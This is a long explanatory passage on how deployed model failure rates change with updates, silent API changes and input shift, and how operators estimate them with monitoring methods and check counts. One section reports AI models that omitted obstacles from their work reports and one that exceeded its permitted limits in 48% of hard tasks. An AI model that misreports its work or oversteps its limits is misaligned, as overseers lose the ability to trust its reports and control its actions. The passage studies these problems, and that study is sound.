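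Sheng and Lu tested several warning signs that an answer is likely to have flipped, all of which can be calculated while the models run. The simplest is the new model's confidence, the probability it assigns to its own answer. Others compare the two versions, for instance by measuring how far their probabilities differ for the same text. Sheng and Lu scored each sign by the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen flip as riskier than a randomly chosen answer that stayed correct. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

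No sign was best everywhere. On MMLU-Pro, the new model's confidence alone scored 0.82 to 0.85. For programs and harder mathematics, comparing the versions often helped, but the most useful comparison varied. On MATH, comparing the versions' probabilities helped in three of the five updates, and comparing their internal states worked better in the other two. Sheng and Lu hypothesize that the kind of task matters because a multiple-choice answer depends on one choice, so confidence in that choice captures most of the relevant information, whereas a program can look probable at every step and still fail because of one wrong line. The flips were not simply the questions that the old model had found hard. On HumanEval, the old model's uncertainty scored only 0.44 to 0.64, and combining several signs rarely beat the best single one.

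The scores above compare flips only with answers that stayed correct, and separating those from the rest requires labels, which is a further obstacle in practice. When Sheng and Lu included all the questions, the score for confidence on MMLU-Pro fell to between 0.59 and 0.63. This drop is expected because confidence is also low on the many questions that neither version can answer. Some comparisons between versions held up better. One fell only from 0.74 to 0.72 on MBPP for the update from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1.

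Sheng and Lu then tried using the warning signs to send the riskiest 10% of cases back to the old model. Sending cases back at random lowers accuracy when the new model is better overall. The update from Qwen2 to Qwen2.5 gained 9.2 points on GSM8K, so sending back a random tenth of the questions would lose about 0.9 points. Choosing the tenth by comparing the versions repaired 27% of the flips but still lowered accuracy by 0.3 points, because the old model also got some questions wrong that the new one had answered correctly. Choosing by confidence caught more of the flips for this update, 40%. For the Llama update on MBPP, comparing the versions caught 31% of the flips and left accuracy unchanged.

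Accuracy clearly rose in only one of the three trials, by 1.8 points for Google's Gemma models on HumanEval. That test has 164 programs, so the gain amounts to three programs, with five flips repaired and about two correct answers lost. Sheng and Lu chose the signs after seeing the results, and they note that a real deployment would need separate calibration. Sending the risky cases to a human reviewer would avoid losing correct answers, but the reviewer would have to check each case. Using most of the signs also requires access to a model's internal calculations, which commercial services do not give their customers.

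### One update, two sets of instructions

The effect of an update also depends on the task. Researchers who build search engines use language models to grade how relevant a passage is to a query, which people used to do. Yu and colleagues replaced the model but kept the grading instructions the same, then compared the model's grades, on a scale from 0 to 3, with human grades in two public collections from 2019 and 2020.

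Yu and colleagues used two sets of instructions. Under the first, UMBRELA, the model grades a passage directly. The second, EXAM, uses a list of questions that a relevant passage should answer. The model rates how well the passage answers each one, and a formula turns the ratings into a grade. Yu and colleagues used the same list for all versions in a model family, so that only the grading could change.

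Replacing OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Mini lowered exact agreement with the human grades in the 2019 collection from 55.8% to 35.6% under UMBRELA, but raised it from 39.0% to 45.1% under EXAM. In the 2020 collection, agreement fell by 22 points under UMBRELA and rose by one point under EXAM. After this update, an UMBRELA user would have had reason to check more, and an EXAM user to check less. A failure rate depends on the model's instructions and task as well as its version.

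Exact agreement is a demanding standard on a four-point scale. Under UMBRELA, GPT-5 Mini's grades had a correlation of 0.56 with the human ones, only slightly below its predecessor's 0.61. This suggests that the new model ordered the passages in much the same way but set the grades at a different level. The update may have done little harm to someone who only needs a ranking, but it could have done considerable harm to someone who discards every passage below grade 2.

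By Yu and colleagues' figures, the update lost about half of the judgements that GPT-4o Mini had right under UMBRELA. They report the loss as 28.0% of those judgements, but their agreement figures imply at least 36%, so the 28.0% must be a share of all the passages graded.

The other model families show no general decline. Gemini Flash Lite agreed with the human graders more often after each release, under both sets of instructions. Qwen's agreement under EXAM in the 2019 collection fell from 48% to 15% with one update and rose to 56% with the next. Smaller updates tended to introduce fewer new errors. Between Gemini 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash, only 2.3% of all grades under UMBRELA went from right to wrong. The differences are probably not due to chance, at least for Gemini Flash, where agreement varied by less than 0.1 points when Yu and colleagues repeated the runs.

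Returning to an older version can introduce more errors than the update did. Updating from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 turned 6.7% of all grades under UMBRELA from right to wrong, but going back would turn 21.8% from right to wrong. A customer who returns to an older model because it is cheaper, or because the new one has failed visibly, may therefore lose more correct answers than they recover.

### When the kind of failure changes

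An update can change how a model fails without changing its overall score. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), OpenAI reported that its new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of whether they behave as intended. They took fewer improper actions in simulated office work, but in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, made these omissions much rarer, so the same model can have different failure rates in different products.

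The previous update had changed a different kind of failure. On its launch page for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI described a test of whether a model stays within its permitted limits when a task is very hard or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without safeguards, exceeded those limits in 48% of cases, while GPT-6 Astra never did.

A checking method that finds one kind of failure may miss another. An improper action leaves a trace, such as a deleted file or a message that should not have been sent. But when a report leaves out an obstacle, nothing in the text looks odd, so a reviewer has to compare the report with what happened to find the omission.

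Suppose that 5% of outputs are wrong both before and after an update, and that the operator checks every output, which takes 1 minute each. Each error the check misses loses the usual 50 minutes. Before the update, the check catches 90% of errors, and missed errors lose an average of 0.25 minutes per output. After the update, it catches only 50%, and the average loss rises to 1.25 minutes. The loss from missed errors is five times as high, even though the failure rate and the checking rate have stayed the same. More checks of the same kind would not help, since the operator already checks everything, but a different kind of check might recover most of the loss.

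### Changes that nobody announces

In the cases above, customers knew they were using a new version, but a model can also change without their knowledge. Companies that run language models as an online service usually give each fixed version its own name, and customers rely on the model behind that name staying the same. The provider can still alter the model's answers if it changes its software or hardware to speed things up, adjusts the model to fix a weakness, or stores the model's numbers at lower precision to save money.

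*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a cheap way to detect that the model behind an API has changed. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and before each one it calculates a probability for every token it could write. Some services return the logarithms of the highest of these probabilities along with the text. The test sends the single letter "x", asks for one token in reply and records the 5 to 20 log probabilities that come with it. Fine-tuning usually alters all of a model's internal numbers slightly, which shifts these log probabilities even for a meaningless prompt.

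The log probabilities also vary a little when the model has not changed, because servers process requests from many customers together and spread them over different machines, so a single reading cannot show that the model has changed. The test collects readings from two periods, averages the log probability of each token within each period, and takes the mean absolute difference between the two sets of averages. To judge whether that difference is large, it shuffles all the readings into two random groups many times and counts how often the difference between the groups is at least as big. In laboratory trials, the test could detect a model that had received a single step of extra training.

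Chauvin and colleagues queried 189 services from 10 providers every hour for more than four months. They used a stricter rule for this, comparing each day's readings with the previous day's and raising an alarm only when the difference was large in itself and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They found 37 suspected changes, in 29 of the services. This comes to 0.86 per service per year, so a firm that relied on ten typical services could expect one about every six weeks. The rate varied widely by provider, from 2.2 a year at Fireworks to none at OpenAI. All but three of the suspected changes affected models whose weights anyone can download, where customers might have expected the most stability.

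The researchers asked some of the providers to confirm earlier suspected changes. Two did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details. Nebius added that it regularly makes changes.

Running the test every hour costs $0.14 a year at the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. A method that compares longer answers to 25 prompts costs $146, and one that asks 100 algebra questions costs $332. The cheap test works only where the provider returns log probabilities. On OpenRouter, a large marketplace for language models, 23% of the reachable services returned them.

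Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, removed that requirement. They used short prompts for which the two most probable replies are almost tied. With the service set to choose the most probable token, such a prompt sometimes produces one reply and sometimes the other. A tiny change in the model breaks the tie, and one of the replies disappears. They found these prompts by trying random ones three times each and keeping those that gave more than one reply. They then recorded 50 replies to each as a reference and compared later samples of three with it.

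A 23-day study of 53 services found eight lasting changes, or about 2.4 per service per year. This is nearly three times the earlier figure, although the study selected inexpensive services and used a different rule for what counted as a change. Hourly monitoring would cost an average of $0.52 per service per year. One of the eight changes occurred because Together AI had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to an entirely different model with 14 billion parameters, according to the company's public change log.

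None of these alarms shows that errors became more frequent. The letter "x" has no correct reply, so a change in the reply contains no information about accuracy. The larger model at Together AI may well have made fewer mistakes than the one that customers asked for. In another suspected change, the text of the tokens changed but their probabilities did not, and Chauvin and colleagues think the provider had probably made only a superficial change to how the service turns text into tokens. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that flagged a change at the provider Parasail, which confirmed that it had switched to another hardware supplier after a machine broke down. An alarm is a reason to recheck some outputs against correct answers, and only those checks can show whether the failure rate has risen, fallen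 or stayed the same. The algebra questions allow such checks because they have right answers, though they cost over two thousand times as much as the letter "x".

### When the service gets worse

Sometimes quality falls and the developer says so. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, opened an investigation in September 2025 after signs of degraded answers, and closed the incident on 17 September (Anthropic, *Model output quality*, 2025). The company blamed three infrastructure faults, in a statement that the programmer Simon Willison quoted on his blog (Willison, 2025). The faults went undetected for weeks, although at their peak they affected 16% of requests to one model, Claude Sonnet 4.

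A second such decline occurred in the spring of 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints about its programming tool to three changes, made and reversed at different times. On 4 March, the company lowered the model's default amount of reasoning before answering, because long waits had made the program seem frozen. It told users about this in the program, and reversed the change on 7 April after they said they preferred better answers. On 26 March, it introduced a fault that made the model lose its earlier reasoning, and it fixed the fault on 10 April. On 16 April, it added an instruction to keep replies short, and removed it four days later.

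The first two problems overlapped for twelve days, and there were six days in April with none of the three. A user who estimated the tool's failure rate over those seven weeks would have averaged several different conditions. The changes also affected different groups of users, so together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. Anthropic began to investigate in early March but at first could not distinguish the complaints from the usual variation in feedback, and its own tests did not reproduce the problems. Fortune (2026) reported that several customers had cancelled their subscriptions and that a senior AI executive at the chip maker AMD had called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks".

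Anthropic had tested the instruction to keep replies short for several weeks and found no loss of quality. It later removed lines from the instructions one at a time and ran a wider set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop. A monitor like the one described by Chauvin and colleagues would probably have missed all three changes, because they were in the programming tool and not in the underlying service, which Anthropic found was unaffected.

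The fault that discarded earlier reasoning got past human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test. To make resuming a session cheaper, Anthropic had meant to clear old reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour. Instead, the program cleared it again at every later step, so the model had less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. Users noticed forgetfulness, repetition and odd decisions. The fault started only after a session had been idle for more than an hour and then lasted for the rest of that session, so users who never left a session idle that long would not have met it.

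## How error rates vary with the input when the model stays the same

Because of the idle-session fault, two customers with the same version of Claude Code could see quite different failure rates. Even without a fault or an update, a model's failure rate changes when people give it different cases.

### What can shift

A *distribution shift* is a change in the inputs a model receives, or in how the correct answers depend on them. Let x be an input and y its label. The probability of meeting a particular pair can be split in two ways:

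P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y|x) = P(y) × P(x|y)

Under *covariate shift*, P(x) changes while P(y|x) stays the same, so the model gets a different mix of inputs but each input still has the same correct answer. Suppose a program that reads invoices gets 1% of typed ones wrong and 11% of handwritten ones. If 5% of the invoices are handwritten, the failure rate is 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 11% = 1.5%. If the handwritten share rises to 30%, the failure rate rises to 0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 11% = 4%, although the program is no worse at reading either kind.

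If a check takes 1 minute and a missed error loses 50, as before, an operator who knows only the overall error rate should go from checking nothing to checking everything. An operator who can see which invoices are handwritten can keep the same rule. The error rate was always above the 2% threshold for handwritten invoices and below it for typed ones, so only the workload changes, from 5 checks per hundred invoices to 30. Covariate shift is therefore fairly harmless to someone who sorts cases by the feature that matters, but it is hard to know which feature that is.

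Under *label shift*, P(y) changes while P(x|y) stays the same. For example, a disease becomes more common, but sick patients look the same as before. Suppose a screening program flags 90% of sick patients and 5% of healthy ones. When the share of sick patients rises from 1% to 20%, the program's overall failure rate rises only from 5.05% to 6%. But the failure rate among patients it doesn't flag rises from 0.1% to 2.6%, while the rate among those it flags falls from 85% to 18%. A doctor who double-checked only the positive results would now have reason to check the negative ones too.

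*Concept drift* is a change in P(y|x), so the same input has a different correct answer. If a new tax rule moves some purchases to another account, the invoices look the same and the program books them as before, but those entries are now wrong. No statistic calculated from the inputs and the program's answers can reveal this.

*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, a review of 136 publications by Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025), uses "label drift" to mean a shift in the model's predictions. Engineers use predictions as a stand-in for accuracy because they can observe them without knowing any correct answers. However, the predictions can also shift when the true share of each label stays the same, because the model has begun to make a new kind of mistake. The review treats out-of-distribution inputs as another cause of trouble. These inputs lie far from the training data and include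 new kinds of case, corrupted files and deliberate attacks.

### One model, many failure rates

A fixed image classifier can fail much more often on some kinds of input than on others. In *When Should We Intervene at Test Time?*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested classifiers that sort small photographs into ten classes, using photographs degraded in fifteen ways. Without any adjustment, the classifiers were right 91% of the time on brightened images, 74% in artificial fog and 25% under one kind of random noise. Their average accuracy was 57%, but their accuracy on nine of the fifteen types of damage differed from that average by more than 15 points.

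The order of the inputs can affect the error rate of models that adjust themselves to incoming data. One method in the same paper recalculates a network's internal scaling from each batch of images. It worked well when the images came in mixed order, but when they were sorted by class, its accuracy was 23%, compared with 51% without the adjustment.

When language models carry out whole tasks, their failure rate depends heavily on the length of the task. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, times skilled people on a large set of tasks and then gives the same tasks to models. A model's *time horizon* is the task length, measured in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

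A horizon of 27 hours implies a different failure rate for each length of task. METR's standard curve assumes that difficulty for a model rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. Suppose, for illustration, that the odds of success halve each time the length doubles. With a horizon of h hours, the failure rate on a task of t hours is then t/(t + h). For h = 27, that gives 3.6% on one-hour tasks, 27% on ten-hour tasks and 79% on hundred-hour tasks. It falls to 2% at 33 minutes, so an operator with a 2% threshold would check everything longer and accept the rest. (This ignores the fact that long tasks also take longer to check and waste more time when they go wrong.)

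An operator who wants to stop checking needs the curve at 98% success, where it is least certain. METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that it doesn't report a 99% horizon because this would require many more tasks, all very short, and a few broken ones could distort the result. The curve may also not be straight there. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted it with 228 tasks and 26 models and found that difficulty barely changes for tasks of 2 to 30 minutes. In the illustration, the straight line puts the failure rate at 1.8% for half-hour tasks and 0.1% for two-minute tasks. If difficulty is flat between those lengths, the model would fail two-minute tasks nearly as often as half-hour ones.

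The human times are uncertain too. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculated that a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The 33-minute limit could then be from 14 to 76 minutes. The doubling times hardly changed in any version of this analysis, so METR's figures are better evidence of how fast models improve than of which tasks an operator can leave unchecked.

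Error rates depend on the type of task as well as its length. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI examined its coding agents' work on AI research. The agents succeeded at 79% of jobs checking on a training run but failed at 75% of complex coding jobs for the software that runs finished models, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026). If a review costs half as much as a missed error, it is worthwhile only when the failure rate is above 50%. An operator should then review all of that code and none of the training-run checks, though the same agents do both.

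A model that scores high on general tests may still fall short in a particular workplace. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from the daily work of the research institute Epoch AI. None met the standard the institute expects of an employee, not even the two that lead its own index of benchmark results.

### A hospital model over the years

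Hospital records can be used to compare the effect of time with the effect of the mix of patients. In *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict whether a patient on a general internal medicine ward would die within 14 days. They trained it on patients from before 2018 and tested it on patients from each later half-year. Its performance fell little or not at all.

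They then trained a model only on patients aged 18 to 52 and tested it on groups that included patients outside that range. This time performance clearly fell, and it fell further as the share of those patients grew. A hospital that rechecked its model every six months would have found nothing in the first case, whereas one that opened a geriatric ward might have needed to recheck within days. The researchers put together the patient mixtures in the second test themselves, so the result shows how sensitive the model is to age but not how often a hospital's patients change that much.

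Both tests replay old records, which is common in this field. Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*, found 78 publications that present a method or tool for monitoring such systems. Only nine evaluated it in live use, and 45 contained no formal evaluation.

### Disagreement as a warning

In the mortality example, a hospital learns within two weeks whether a prediction was right. In other settings, labels may take years to arrive or require an expert's time. Several methods therefore try to detect or estimate a loss of accuracy with few or no labels.

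Nguyen and colleagues' method, D3M, uses disagreement. Many slightly different models can fit the same training data about equally well. On familiar inputs they mostly give the same answers, but on unfamiliar ones, where the training data did not settle the answer, they tend to differ. D3M works in three steps:

1. *Train.* The last layer of the network produces a probability distribution over possible scores for each input, instead of a single set of scores. The model's official answer comes from the average of that distribution.
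2. *Calibrate.* D3M takes a batch of inputs from the original source and draws many alternative sets of answers from the distribution. For each set it counts the share of answers that differ from the official ones, and it keeps the largest share. It repeats this for many batches to learn how large that number normally gets.
3. *Deploy.* D3M calculates the same number for a batch of new inputs. If it is higher than in 90% of the calibration batches, D3M raises an alarm.

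On unchanged data, this gives a false alarm for about one batch in ten. Nguyen and colleagues measured how often the method detected a real loss of accuracy at that setting:

| Test data | 10 inputs | 20 inputs | 50 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease, patients from other hospitals | 38% | 25% | 69% |
| Newly collected photographs | 40% | 45% | 74% |
| Tissue slides from other hospitals | 89% | 93% | 99% |

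The slides differ in staining and in how the hospitals captured the images, and D3M detects these differences from very few slides. The heart disease results are much weaker, and they varied so much between runs (a standard deviation of 33 points for batches of 50) that the dip at 20 inputs is probably noise. Detectron, an older method, did better on the heart disease data with 20 or 50 inputs, but it needs the original training data and retrains a network for each test.

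The value of a 69% alarm rate depends on how rare the problem is. If one batch in twenty comes from a period of lower accuracy, D3M would correctly flag about 35 of every 1,000 batches and wrongly flag up to 95, so up to about three in four alarms would be false. That may be acceptable if an alarm only leads someone to check a few dozen outputs.

D3M's guarantees depend on assumptions about the shift, chiefly that disagreement rises when accuracy falls. This assumption fails under pure concept drift, where the inputs stay the same and only the correct answers change. Disagreement then doesn't rise, so D3M raises no more alarms than before. D3M can also miss inputs on which the model is wrong but gives its answer a high probability, because it draws the alternative answers from the model's own probabilities. But it raised few alarms on the hospital data after 2018, when the patients changed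 and accuracy did not. Methods that react to any change in the inputs gave more false alarms there.

### Borrowing labels from similar cases

D3M gives a warning but no failure rate, and the rule pL > c requires one. *Incremental Uncertainty-aware Performance Monitoring with Active Labeling Intervention* (Koebler, Decker and colleagues, 2025) estimates the rate itself, for shifts that happen gradually. Its method, IUPM, starts with a labelled sample. It matches the cases in the first unlabelled sample with the labelled ones so that the total distance between partners is as small as possible (optimal transport), and gives each new case the labels of its partners. It then matches each later sample with the one before it in the same way, so the original labels pass from sample to sample. Comparing the model's answers with these borrowed labels gives an estimated failure rate.

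Step-by-step matching matters when a shift is large but each step is small. In one test, two crescent-shaped groups of points rotate by 2 degrees per step for 100 steps. After half a turn, each group is roughly where the other began, so matching the latest points directly with the original ones gives many of them the wrong label. Direct matching misjudged accuracy by 23 to 25 percentage points on average, compared with 8 to 10 for step-by-step matching.

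IUPM assumes that neighbouring cases in consecutive samples have similar labels. Koebler and colleagues proved that the error of the estimate is then at most the sum of LₜƐₜ over all steps, where Ɛₜ is how far the inputs move in a step and Lₜ is how quickly labels can change with distance. If each step can add one point of error, the estimate may be 20 points off after 20 steps. IUPM therefore also tracks how uncertain each case's label is, based on whether the case has inherited conflicting labels. When the average uncertainty passes a threshold, IUPM has a person label the most uncertain half of the current sample.

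In the tests on artificial data points, 100 steps required 10 to 15 rounds of labelling, so people labelled 5% to 7.5% of the cases. Choosing cases at random required about twice as many rounds for a similar accuracy. On handwritten digits that turned upside down over 20 steps, the estimate was wrong by an average of 9.9 percentage points without new labels and 7.2 with them. On photographs with gradually worsening damage, the error was 5.4 points without new labels and 4.9 with them. An estimate that is off by 5 points is far too imprecise for an operator with a 2% threshold, but it can still reveal a collapse.

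Koebler and colleagues also used real photographs from American school yearbooks. They trained a classifier to tell male from female students in portraits from 1930 to 1934, then tested it on portraits from 1936 to 2013. It did well until 1966, then became much worse, and partly recovered by 1996. A likely reason for the decline is that many young men around 1980 wore their hair much as women had in the 1930s. IUPM was the only method tested that tracked the decline and partial recovery.

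IUPM handles sudden change poorly. If the 1980 portraits had replaced the 1960 ones overnight, a long-haired man's nearest neighbours might well have been women, and he would have inherited the wrong label. IUPM also misses concept drift when the inputs don't change, because each case inherits the old label. New labels would reveal the drift, but IUPM triggers new labelling only when the old labels conflict.

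### Correcting a cheap judge with a few real checks

A firm may be able to have a second model judge every output, at almost no cost, while a person checks only a few. The judge will make mistakes of its own. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, use the person's checks to correct for them. In its simplest form, their estimate for one round is

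failure rate = judge's rate on unchecked outputs + (person's rate − judge's rate) on checked outputs

Suppose the judge flags errors in 3% of 1,000 unchecked outputs. A person checks another 100 and finds 6 errors, but the judge flagged only 4 of them. The estimate is 3% + (6% − 4%) = 5%. The judge's systematic mistakes cancel because they affect both of its rates equally, so the estimate is right on average however bad the judge is.

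A good judge makes the estimate more precise. Suppose the true failure rate is 5% and the judge misses 40% of errors but never flags a correct output. With 100 human checks alone, the standard error is 2.2 percentage points. Adding the judge's verdicts on 1,000 more outputs lowers it to 1.5, which would otherwise take about 210 human checks. A judge that makes frequent, erratic mistakes adds little and can make the estimate worse, so Zhang and colleagues weight its verdicts and adjust the weight using earlier rounds.

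Their method, PPRM, compares this estimate with the failure rate before deployment. It raises an alarm when a cautious lower bound on the current average exceeds a cautious upper bound on the original rate by more than a set tolerance. Bounds of this kind come from sequential tests on labelled checks. The chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below a limit that the user chooses, whatever the kind of shift or the quality of the judge. Zhang and colleagues tested PPRM on image classification, on a language model with another language model as judge, and on a telecommunications receiver. PPRM gave earlier and more accurate warnings than methods that use only labelled or only unlabelled data.

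PPRM gets some real labels in every round, so it can detect concept drift, which D3M and IUPM can miss completely. But those labels have to come from a random sample. If the person checks only outputs that look suspicious, the correction doesn't apply to the rest.

PPRM can also be slow to detect a late change, because it tests the average failure rate since deployment. Suppose a system's failure rate is 2% for 100 rounds and then jumps to 10%, with a tolerance of 2 points. Even if every rate were known exactly, the average would not pass the 4% limit until the 34th round after the jump. If the bad period lasted only 20 rounds, the average would peak at 3.3% and no alarm would be due. If the jump came after only 10 good rounds, the average would pass the limit in 4 rounds. An operator could restart the average from time to time, but this would require more labels or raise the risk of false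 alarms.

### Letting the model's confidence direct the checks

A simpler approach, which seems to make the methods above unnecessary, is to use the probability that most classifiers attach to each answer. If these probabilities are *calibrated*, answers given with 97% confidence are right 97% of the time, and the operator can check every answer with a confidence below 98%. This would be better than any single checking rate because each output would have its own p. It would also adapt to a harder mix of cases, since more answers would fall below 98%.

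The proposal is sound for familiar inputs if someone has tested the calibration, but it can fail on unfamiliar ones. A classifier divides its probability among the classes it was trained on, so one trained on cats and dogs has to label a fox as one or the other. It may do so with high confidence, because its training didn't cover what probability to assign to an animal that is neither.

In Koebler and colleagues' comparisons, confidence was least reliable when the inputs had changed most. If confidence were calibrated, its average would equal the model's accuracy. On the rotating digits, average confidence differed from accuracy by 49 points. A more refined method, which sets a confidence threshold on the original data and counts how many new answers exceed it, was off by 48 points. Confidence did much better with milder changes. On the damaged photographs, the threshold method was off by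 6.6 points, not far behind IUPM, and on rotated photographs it was more accurate than IUPM.

These figures concern the average level of confidence. A model that is overconfident in all its answers may still be less confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones, so checking the least confident tenth could still find more errors than checking a random tenth. The danger is that the rest go unchecked. Suppose that at first 10% of outputs have low confidence and a failure rate of 15%, while the other 90% have a failure rate of 0.5%. Checking only the low-confidence group takes 0.33 minutes per output, counting both checks and missed errors, against 1 minute for checking everything. If unfamiliar inputs then raise the share of low-confidence outputs to 15%, their failure rate to 40%, and the failure rate of the confident outputs to 8%, the same policy takes 3.55 minutes per output, nearly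 all of it from errors in unchecked outputs.

The operator would notice that the checks find more errors, but could easily conclude that the policy is working well. More checks of the same kind would not correct this impression. Zhang, Li and colleagues, who studied which of several prediction methods to use on a batch of images, worked out what happens when the labelled cases are unrepresentative. If one method is better by Δ, the selection of cases biases the comparison by b, and single comparisons have a standard deviation of σ, the chance of picking the worse method after m labels is

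Φ(−√m (Δ + b)/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Let Δ be 3 points, b minus 5 points and σ 40 points. The chance of a wrong choice is 69% after 100 labels and 94% after 1,000. Without the bias, it would fall from 23% to 1%.

Confidence also gives no sign of errors caused by pure concept drift. It depends only on the input and the model, so when the tax rule changes, the invoice program assigns the same confidence to entries that are now wrong as it did when they were right.

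The operator can guard against both problems by also checking a small random sample of the confident outputs. In the example, checking 2% of them means 17 checks per thousand outputs, which take 17 minutes. In those 17 checks, the operator would find at least one error about one time in twelve at the old failure rate of 0.5%, and about three times in four at 8%.

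## How many checks it takes to learn the current failure rate

Seventeen checks may reveal that a system has collapsed, but they are far too few to measure its failure rate. Both rules for setting a checking rate depend on the failure rate (λ for persistent faults, p for isolated errors). The operator can work out the costs of checks and failures beforehand, but usually has to estimate the failure rate from checks. So the operator has to do some checking before calculating how much is worthwhile.

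More checks make the estimate more precise, but they take time to collect, and the system may change in the meantime. An average of last quarter's checks estimates last quarter's failure rate, which may differ from the current one.

### When no check has found a failure

Suppose that n checks in a row have found nothing wrong. If the failure rate is p and the outcomes are independent, the probability of such a run is (1 − p)ⁿ. By the usual convention, a 95% upper bound excludes every p that would have given the run a chance of less than 5%. The bound is therefore the solution of (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = −3.00, and for small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p. Hence:

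upper bound on p ≈ 3/n

This is the *rule of three*. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons who read about an operation that has had no complications so far, and describes it as good enough when there are more than 30 cases.

To show that a failure rate is below 0.1%, an operator needs about 3,000 checks without a failure, which takes 60 days at 50 checks a day. OpenAI's last two major releases came 75 days apart, which would leave 15 days to use the result. Google's Gemini Flash versions came about five weeks apart on average. That allows time for 1,750 checks, which would show that the rate is below 0.17% if none found a failure.

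Sixty days is also the best case, because it assumes that none of the 3,000 checks finds a failure. A system with a true failure rate of 0.05%, half the limit, would pass all 3,000 only 22% of the time. With one failure, the operator needs about 4,700 checks to reach the same bound, and with two failures, about 6,300.

For persistent faults, the bound depends on running time. If a system has run for T hours without a fault, the 95% upper bound on λ is 3/T. Showing that λ is below 0.001 per hour takes 3,000 hours, or 125 days, of continuous running without a fault. Checking every hour instead of every ten hours would find a fault sooner but would not shorten the 125 days.

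One objection to the rule of three is that a cautious bound is the wrong number to use in a decision. The rule pL > c compares average costs, so p should be the average of its plausible values. In the earlier example, a check is worthwhile when the failure rate is above 2%. After 100 clean checks, the upper bound is 3%, which suggests checking everything. But if the operator initially thought all failure rates equally likely, the average after those checks is 1/102, or 0.98%, and checking everything would waste time. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2022) concludes that it is "better to be candid than conservative" and warns that conservative bounds can backfire in this way.

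An honest estimate requires a prior, meaning a probability for each possible failure rate before the checks begin, and the choice of prior matters when data are scarce. If all rates start out equally probable, the expected failure rate falls below 2% after 49 clean checks. With the Jeffreys prior, another standard choice when nothing is known about the rate, it takes 25. The rule of three requires 149. An operator who knows how similar systems have performed should use that knowledge, since even the two supposedly neutral priors give check counts that differ by a factor of about two.

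*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* raises another problem, which is that a combined bound becomes more pessimistic with each bound added to it. Suppose a task has ten steps, and each step has passed 300 checks without a failure. The rule puts each step's failure rate below 1%, and adding the bounds gives 10% for the whole task. But if the ten rates did add up to 10%, the chance of seeing no failure in all those checks would be about e^(−30), or one in ten trillion. The correct 95% bound on the sum is 1%.

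### Averaging a rate that drifts

When the failure rate drifts, old checks become misleading, so the operator has to decide how many to keep. Suppose the rate changes by d with every check, and the operator averages the last n results. Chance gives this average a variance of p(1 − p)/n. The average also lags, because the typical check in it is n/2 checks old, and since then the rate has moved by nd/2. The mean squared error is the variance plus the square of the lag:

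p(1 − p)/n + n²d²/4

A longer window reduces chance error and increases the lag. Setting the derivative, −p(1 − p)/n² + nd²/2, equal to zero gives the best window:

n³ = 2p(1 − p)/d²

Suppose p is 2% and d is 0.00001, so the rate moves by one percentage point in a thousand checks. Then n³ is 392 million and the best window is about 730 checks, or 15 days at 50 a day. The typical error is 0.63 percentage points, which is large compared with a threshold of 2%. Halving the window raises the error only to 0.75 points, and doubling it only to 0.82.

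Drift also increases the number of checks needed for a precise estimate. When the failure rate is constant, four times as many checks halve the error, and the operator can collect them slowly. But if the rate drifts, the operator has to check more often to reduce d, the drift per check. At the best window, the error is proportional to the cube root of d, so halving the error takes eight times as many checks per day.

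The formula requires d, which the operator may not know and can't estimate reliably from the checks inside the window. If the operator fits a straight line to n results, the standard error of the slope is √(12p(1 − p)/n³). At the best window for estimating the current rate, this equals √6 × d, or about 2.4 times the drift itself, so that window is too short to show whether the rate is drifting. The operator has to get d from longer records or from knowledge of the system.

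Choosing checks well can partly make up for having few of them. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) notes that failures in a stable system are so rare that most randomly chosen checks find nothing. It proposes sorting the outputs into groups, checking more in the groups where errors are likely, and weighting the results by each group's true share. Suppose again that 10% of outputs have low confidence and a failure rate of 15%, while the rest have a rate of 0.5%. If 36 of every 100 checks go to the low-confidence group, they estimate the overall rate as precisely as 194 random checks. The estimate stays right on average even if the groups' failure rates change, because the operator still samples at random within each group. The gain shrinks if confidence is a poor predictor of errors.

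### Noticing a sudden change

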